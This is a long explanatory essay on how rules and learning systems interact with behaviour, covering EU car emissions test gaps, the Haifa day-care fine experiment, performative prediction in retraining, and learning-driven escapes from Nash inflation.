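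Almasi and colleagues explain the swings by elections, whereas Kane explains them by avoidance. In their model, a competent politician can tell how risky a financial innovation is, but voters cannot. Suppose voters expect a capital requirement of 10% to be right, and the politician knows that 8% would be enough. If she sets 8%, voters may not be sure that she knows more than they do. She might set 6% to convince them, because a politician who did not know the risk would be afraid to go so low. If the innovation is dangerous, she sets the requirement too high. The model therefore produces excessive deregulation in good times and excessive regulation in bad ones, even when no firm exploits a loophole. Almasi and colleagues also find that political polarisation makes this worse.

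Deregulation may be worthwhile even if it makes crises more likely. Grimm, Schularick and Verner find that only liberalisations that directly expand the supply of credit lead to booms and busts. They estimate that financial liberalisation is beneficial overall unless people are quite strongly averse to risk, so the point in a cycle when rules are loosest is not necessarily the furthest from the goal.

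Researchers also disagree about how complex new rules should be. Kane called it a sucker's game to let capital requirements become as complex and political as Basel's. Giannetti (2026) finds that complexity appears to make strict rules harder to circumvent, and that the harm arises when complex rules are lax, in which case bank shares did about 16% worse than the market. Both could be right if each added clause closes one loophole but occasionally opens another.

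### Official and real emissions of European cars

Researchers have to infer how much risk a bank is hiding, but they can compare a car's official test result with the fuel that drivers burn. Since 2009, the EU has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits apply to emissions in a laboratory test, but the goal is lower emissions on the road.

Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), real CO2 emissions were 4% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and about 37% above it for cars from 2016. These estimates come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), an International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) report that uses records from a German website where drivers log their fuel use.

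An earlier edition, ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2024), puts official emissions at 146 grams per kilometre in 2009 and real emissions at 172, a gap of about 18%. The gap grew by roughly 14 percentage points in the eight years before the limits and by 19 in the seven years after. The limits may have encouraged carmakers to design for the test, but they cannot fully explain the gap's growth. Some countries already taxed cars by their official emissions, which gave carmakers an earlier reason to keep the figures low. Changes in how people drive could also widen the gap, even if carmakers did not game the test.

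In September 2017, the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to normal driving. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT expected this to roughly halve the gap. In Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Peter Mock, the ICCT's European director, warned that the new test had its own loopholes, which could let the gap grow again.

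Both predictions seem to have been right. Earlier ICCT studies of the drivers' records put the gap at about 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for cars from 2022. The revision lowered the gap by more than expected, but the gap then began to rise.

Much of the initial fall came from a change of scale. The ICCT's conversion assumes that the same car scores 21% higher on the new test than on the old one. Dividing 1.37 by 1.21 gives 1.13, so a change of test alone would turn a gap of 37% into one of 13%. The change of scale gives buyers a more accurate figure but does not reduce emissions.

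The ICCT also estimated that, on the old scale, official emissions in 2022 would have been 118 grams against real emissions of 162, again a gap of 37%. By that estimate, the old test would have been as misleading five years after the revision as it was at its worst. The estimate depends on one average conversion factor and on drivers who chose to record their fuel use. In their newer analysis of data from the same website, Díaz and colleagues find a gap of 11% to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023, equivalent to about 35% on the old scale.

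### What the on-board meters recorded

The carmakers' association ACEA objected to the 2024 study, arguing that the drivers' records were not fully representative and that the only official source was the fuel meters on board the cars (e-mc2.gr, *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). These meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021, record all the fuel a car burns and the distance it covers.

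The European Commission's first results covered more than 617,000 cars. InsideEVs' *Europe may ditch WLTP* reports that petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. Díaz and colleagues later analysed data from about 7.8 million cars and weighted them to match the cars actually sold:

| Year of registration | Gap for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
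|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17.7% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18.3% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19.2% | 401% |

ACEA was right that the drivers' records were unrepresentative, but the records understated the gap. The website covers few company cars, which may partly explain the difference.

The speed at which the gap is growing is less certain. Without the weighting, the 2023 figure for cars other than plug-in hybrids would be about 23%, as it is with the Commission's method. Meter data covered only 13% of cars from that year, compared with about 42% for 2021, and the sample may contain too many expensive models because their makers collect data remotely. The rise from 2021 to 2022 is based on larger samples, but it is only 0.6 percentage points. *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), an independent report by the Government of the Netherlands based on fuel card data, also finds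 that the gap for petrol and diesel cars has been growing again since 2022.

Díaz and colleagues also estimate how much the regulation reduced emissions on the road. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%.

The 1% figure probably understates the fall. The 2018 estimate uses drivers' records, while the 2023 estimate uses on-board meters, which show a larger gap for the same kind of car. If both estimates had used drivers' records, the fall would have been roughly 6%, still much less than 16%.

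Most of the real reduction came from battery electric cars. They emit no CO2 from the tailpipe in the laboratory or on the road, so for them a better score always means lower tailpipe emissions. The limits worked best where carmakers could improve their scores only by reducing actual emissions. However, electric cars still have a gap between official and real energy use. According to the Dutch report, their real consumption is rising while their official consumption falls.

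### Plug-in hybrids and the next correction

Plug-in hybrids can run on a battery or an engine, so their official emissions depend on the share of distance they are assumed to drive on electricity. The regulation sets this share, called the utility factor, based on the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre with its engine running and none on battery power. With an assumed electric share of 85%, its official figure is 24 grams. If its owner drives only 25% of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 grams, five times the official figure.

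That is about the average for 2023. The new test made the laboratory part more realistic, but this gap arises mostly from an assumption about how much drivers run on battery power. A carmaker can improve the official figure by fitting a larger battery, whether or not the owner charges it. Plug-in hybrids can still emit less than combustion cars. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives their real emissions in the Commission's first data as 139.5 grams per kilometre, about 23% below the combustion-car average.

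In 2025 the EU changed the formula to assume less electric driving, and a second correction is due in 2027. On-board data are not yet available for cars from 2025, so nobody knows how much of the gap the first correction removed. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) quotes Mock's view that the official figures are still inaccurate after that correction.

The meters could make later revisions much faster, which would lower R in the two-speed model. The gap had already reached 18% in 2009, but the new test arrived only in 2017. The first on-board data, for cars from 2021, came out in 2024. New car models will have to send their data wirelessly from November 2026, which should shorten the delay further.

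EU law also requires the Commission to assess a mechanism that would, from 2030, automatically correct for a growing gap. Under the ICCT's version, which it says could start in 2027, a manufacturer's target becomes stricter as its gap widens. If the target is 100 grams and the gap grows from 18% to 20%, cars that meet the target emit 120 grams on the road instead of 118. Lowering the target to 98.3 grams brings them back to 118, so a carmaker would gain nothing by widening the gap.

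The mechanism would leave the original 18% in place. It could also create a version of the ratchet effect, because a carmaker with a large gap in the starting year would have more room later. Regulators can prevent this ratchet effect by choosing as the starting year a past year for which the meters have already recorded the gap.

The European Parliament is renegotiating the CO2 targets, and newmobility.news reports that a preliminary draft would suspend future corrections to the plug-in formula. Carmakers say their customers are now driving more on electricity. If they are right, the on-board data will show a smaller gap, and a formula based on those data would give carmakers credit for it.

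## When history decides: a withdrawn day-care fine and a re-estimated inflation model

Ending the American interest ceilings did not bring back the banking system of 1932. But so much else had changed in fifty years that the episode can't show what withdrawing a rule does by itself. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four, the comparison group, never had a fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the count continued for four more weeks.

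| Weeks | Late pickups per week, centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, comparison centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (fine withdrawn) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

With about 34 children per centre and five pickups a week per child, the share of late pickups rose from roughly 5% to 11%. Six centres is a small sample, but in every one lateness was at least 90% higher after the fine than before it. Lateness showed no upward trend at the comparison centres, so the time of year can't explain the rise. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but this one was less than the price of an hour of babysitting.

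### Why lateness stayed high

The fine may have given parents information. Their contract stated the opening hours but not what would happen if they came late. A parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. After the fine was announced, parents could conclude that 10 shekels was the worst they faced, and they still knew this after it was withdrawn. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game in which parents do not know whether the owner is willing to exclude a child, and infer from a fine that she is not.

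Lateness may also have two stable levels. A parent whose child is the only one left at four o'clock is keeping a teacher from going home, but if five children are still there, a sixth makes almost no difference. So parents have more reason to be punctual where others are. A temporary fine could push a centre from the low level of lateness to the high one, and lateness would stay high after the fine ended.

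On the third reading, which concerns social norms, the teacher was doing parents a favour before the fine, and people try not to abuse favours. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, and it remained a service when the price fell to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini admit that this explanation needs three separate norms to account for three facts, and they do not claim to know which reading is right.

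Which reading is right matters to a manager who wants parents to be punctual again. If parents have learned that the owner is mild, she needs a credible threat, though new families who never saw the fine might be punctual without one. If lateness has two stable levels, new families would soon be as late as everyone else, and punctuality would return only if enough parents changed their habits at the same time.

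In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. They made some changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested, and the managers agreed to let him call and ask about the study. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The families who were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. This supports the original result, but the same researchers ran both studies in the same kind of centre.

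In one French city, lateness did not rise when municipal day-care centres introduced a fine. The fine grew with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen. The result fits the first reading, although the two schemes also differed in other ways.

### When the past wears off

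The credit-scoring results assumed that a given model always produces the same data. In the day-care centres, the same rule, no fine, produced 8 late pickups a week before the fine and almost 19 after it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for this by letting new data depend on both the present model and the previous data:

new data = Tr(previous data; model)

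The sensitivity ε limits how much the current population and the model can affect the next round's population. If two populations face different models, then after one round they differ by at most ε times the sum of the distance between the original populations and the distance between the models. If ε is below 1 and the institution keeps the same model, the map from one round's population to the next is a contraction, so the effect of past data fades and the data approach a single distribution that depends only on the model.

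Four weeks were too short to show whether this would have happened in Haifa. If lateness had moved back towards 8 by 10% of the remaining distance each week, it would have averaged about 16 in the last four weeks, well below the 18.7 in the table. At 2% a week, it would have averaged about 18, which is hard to distinguish from no return at all in such noisy counts. Yet even at 2%, most of the increase would have disappeared within two years.

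Retraining needs a stricter condition to converge here, because the model keeps changing while the data are still adjusting to earlier models. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the same stable combination of model and data from any starting point if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ are again the smoothness and curvature of the loss. For squared error, ε must be below 0.5, compared with 1 when the data depended only on the current model.

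Their example shows why the limit has to be lower. Each outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current model, and the best new model equals the latest outcome. Retraining therefore follows

θ(t+1) = 1 + 2ε·θ(t)

With ε = 0.4, successive models are 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and they approach 5. With ε = 0.6, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit, even though the data would settle if any one model were kept. Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining doesn't prevent this growth. The outcome then settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so at ε = 0.6 each retraining multiplies the distance between successive models by 1.5.

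Even temporary effects of history can matter to the people who live through them. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants fell into three groups. One reacted to the current credit model, and the other two reacted to models one and two rounds old. The model eventually converged, and the lender then rated all three groups alike. Over the first ten rounds, however, the best-informed group received about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one.

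*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption that the influence of earlier models fades over time. It allows data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, and calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. By this standard, a process can be stable at whatever outcome its history has led to, even a bad one.

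### Two services and their first users

A small initial difference can also determine which of several stable outcomes a process reaches. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies users who move towards services that predict their tastes well, while each service retrains on the users it has.

Suppose that two equally large groups use services A and B, and that the ideal model is 0 for younger users and 1 for older users. The error for each group is the squared distance from its ideal. Younger users spend 51% of their time with A and older users 49%, and both spend the rest with B. Each service fits its model to the average of its users, so A chooses 0.49 and B chooses 0.51. A now suits younger users slightly better, so they spend more time there, which moves A's model further towards their ideal. Under one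 of the updating rules that Dean and colleagues consider, at a fairly fast setting, younger users' share of time with A rises from 51% to 53%, 62%, 84% and 99% in successive rounds. If that share had started at 49%, they would have moved to B just as quickly, and if it had started at exactly 50%, it would never have changed.

Both of these outcomes serve everyone perfectly, so the start decides only which service gets which group. With more groups than services, it can also decide how good the outcome is. Take three groups with ideals at 0, 1 and 5 that make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users:

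| Groups that share a service | The two models | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.5 and 5 | 0.225 |
| Second and third | 0 and 1.73 | 1.31 |

Both outcomes are stable, because every group prefers the service it already uses. In the worse one, the second group's error is 0.53, and it would be 1 with the other service. If the whole group switched anyway, the services would retrain to 0.5 and 5, and the group's error would fall to 0.25. No member has a reason to switch first, but a temporary subsidy that moved the group for long enough for the services to retrain would improve the outcome permanently.

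Dean and colleagues prove that the average error over all users never rises in this process, so the process can't cycle between lower and higher error. It can still get stuck at a local minimum, as in the second row. Finding the best division of users is equivalent to a standard clustering problem that is NP-hard in general, so simple retraining can't be expected to find it every time.

Adding services usually helps. If a service whose users have different ideals splits into two identical ones, even the slightest difference that then arises leads users to divide between them, and the average error falls. In a simulation with 50 groups, however, some groups were worse off after a new service appeared.

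### A government that believes its own data

In the examples so far, people were stuck because of what others were doing. A decision-maker can also be stuck because its own policy determines what it learns. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, analyse such a case, which Sargent had explored in a 1999 book. Their government wants both inflation and unemployment to be low. In their model economy, unemployment follows

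unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + chance

The public's forecasts are right on average. Unemployment therefore averages 5% at any steady rate of inflation, and falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. The best steady policy is zero inflation.

The government doesn't know that expectations matter. It fits a straight line to past inflation and unemployment, then chooses the inflation rate that minimises the sum of their squares according to that line. Suppose that inflation has long been 5%, apart from small random errors in carrying out the policy. When it happens to be 5.3%, unemployment averages 4.7%. The line that fits such data is

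unemployment = 10 − inflation

According to this line, zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment, and the best choice is 5% of each. The government keeps inflation at 5%, which produces more data of the same kind.

This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if people acted differently. Like a performatively stable model, the line is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. At zero inflation the sum of squares would be about 25 instead of 50, but the government believes it would be 100. It could discover its mistake only by trying a much lower rate, which it doesn't do because it expects the result to be worse.

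If the government collected plenty of data at each steady inflation rate before choosing the next, inflation would converge to 5% from any starting rate. At a steady rate x, the fitted line is (5 + x) − inflation, and the best response to that line is (5 + x)/2. Starting from zero, inflation would run 0, 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, approaching 5%. This process is a contraction, but it moves inflation away from the best policy. A government that knew the true model but could not commit to a policy would end at the same 5%, which is the "Nash inflation" of the title.

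### Escapes to low inflation

Cho and colleagues assume that the government gives recent data more weight because it suspects that the economy changes over time. If each new observation gets a weight of 1%, one from a hundred periods ago counts about a third as much as the latest. Random shocks therefore never average out completely, and the fitted line keeps moving a little.

Usually these movements fade, but occasionally a run of shocks makes the trade-off between inflation and unemployment look weaker. If the slope of the fitted line changes from −1 to −0.8 and the line still passes through 5% inflation and 5% unemployment, the government lowers inflation to about 4.4%. The public comes to expect this, so unemployment stays at 5%. The data now include two different inflation rates with the same unemployment, which makes the fitted line even flatter. The government cuts inflation again,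 and this repeats until the trade-off seems to vanish and inflation is close to zero. Only the first step requires unusual shocks, because the later cuts result from ordinary learning from the new data.

At this point the government believes that inflation has no effect on unemployment. That is wrong, because unexpected inflation does lower unemployment, but the belief leads to the best policy.

But once inflation is steady near zero, the data from the period of falling inflation gradually lose weight. The remaining variation in inflation comes from random errors, and in those data an extra point of inflation again goes with one point less unemployment. The government starts to use this trade-off, the public adjusts its expectations, and inflation drifts back towards 5%.

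In simulations, inflation repeatedly stays near 5% for a while, drops quickly and then climbs back slowly. This pattern resembles a cycle, but it depends on shocks. Without them, this government would stay at 5% forever, whereas learners in matching pennies circle the equilibrium even without chance events. Escapes follow a predictable route but happen at unpredictable times. In 1,000 simulated runs, the time until the first escape had a roughly exponential distribution. If the distribution were exactly exponential, the chance of an escape in the next period would not depend on how long the government had already waited.

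Escapes become much rarer as the weight on new data, g, falls. When g is small, the average wait for an escape grows roughly in proportion to e^(S/g), where S measures how unlikely the necessary shocks are. Cho and colleagues calculate an S of about 0.0005 for this simple model, so halving g from 0.0001 to 0.00005 raises e^(S/g) from about 150 to more than 20,000. If the government gave all past data equal weight, its estimates would settle permanently. Keeping old data helped to stabilise retraining in the credit example, but here it would keep the government at the wrong inflation rate.

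A government with a slightly richer model escapes more often. If its equation includes past inflation and unemployment, it can conclude that inflation lowers unemployment only temporarily. That conclusion is closer to the truth and also leads it to choose almost no inflation.

### American inflation as a test

US inflation rose in the 1970s and fell quickly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker ran the Federal Reserve. Although this looks like an escape, *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (Sargent, Williams and Zha, 2004) reports that earlier attempts to fit models of such escapes to the US data did not come close to explaining the rise and fall.

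Their own version did much better. Using monthly data from 1960 to 2003, they estimated how fast the government thought the economy was changing, instead of fixing this in advance. For most of the period, the model's forecasts for the next month were within half a percentage point of actual inflation. It also did well at the harder task of medium-term forecasting. Its forecast from April 1980, when inflation was at its second peak, showed almost no chance of rising inflation.

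The new estimates reverse the earlier account, in which low inflation was a lucky escape. They put the effect of unexpected inflation on unemployment close to zero, which implies that the self-confirming equilibrium is about 2.2% inflation, near the assumed target of 2%. In this account, shocks made the government overestimate the trade-off, which temporarily raised inflation in the 1970s, and inflation returned towards equilibrium under Volcker. Learning from shocks remains central to the explanation.

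The new version is also open to doubt. The researchers inferred the government's beliefs from the same inflation that these beliefs are supposed to explain. The accurate monthly forecasts are weak evidence, because a rule that predicts no change from one month to the next makes errors of similar size. A purely statistical model did better on a formal measure of fit, though Sargent and colleagues caution that this may depend on their prior assumptions.

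Another objection is to the original model's assumption that the government chooses inflation because it wants unemployment below the 5% that the economy can sustain. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, questioned whether its officials ever had this aim. Sargent and colleagues set the unemployment target at 1% and estimated the sustainable rate at 6.1%. They report that narrowing the gap between the two barely changes their results, so the objection weakens the original model more than theirs.

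The theory is also sensitive to the government's assumptions about how the economy drifts, which are hard to observe. Sargent and Williams show in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* that these assumptions affect how often escapes happen and in which direction they go, and that some assumptions produce instability and cycles.

Inflation became steadier as well as lower after the 1970s. To explain both changes, Ellison and Yates had to alter Sargent's model so that policymakers could respond to some of the shocks (*Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, 2007). Sargent and colleagues also cite work by Parkin and Ireland that explains inflation's rise and fall without any learning. In that work, the government's aims stay the same and inflation follows slow changes in the unemployment rate that the economy can sustain.
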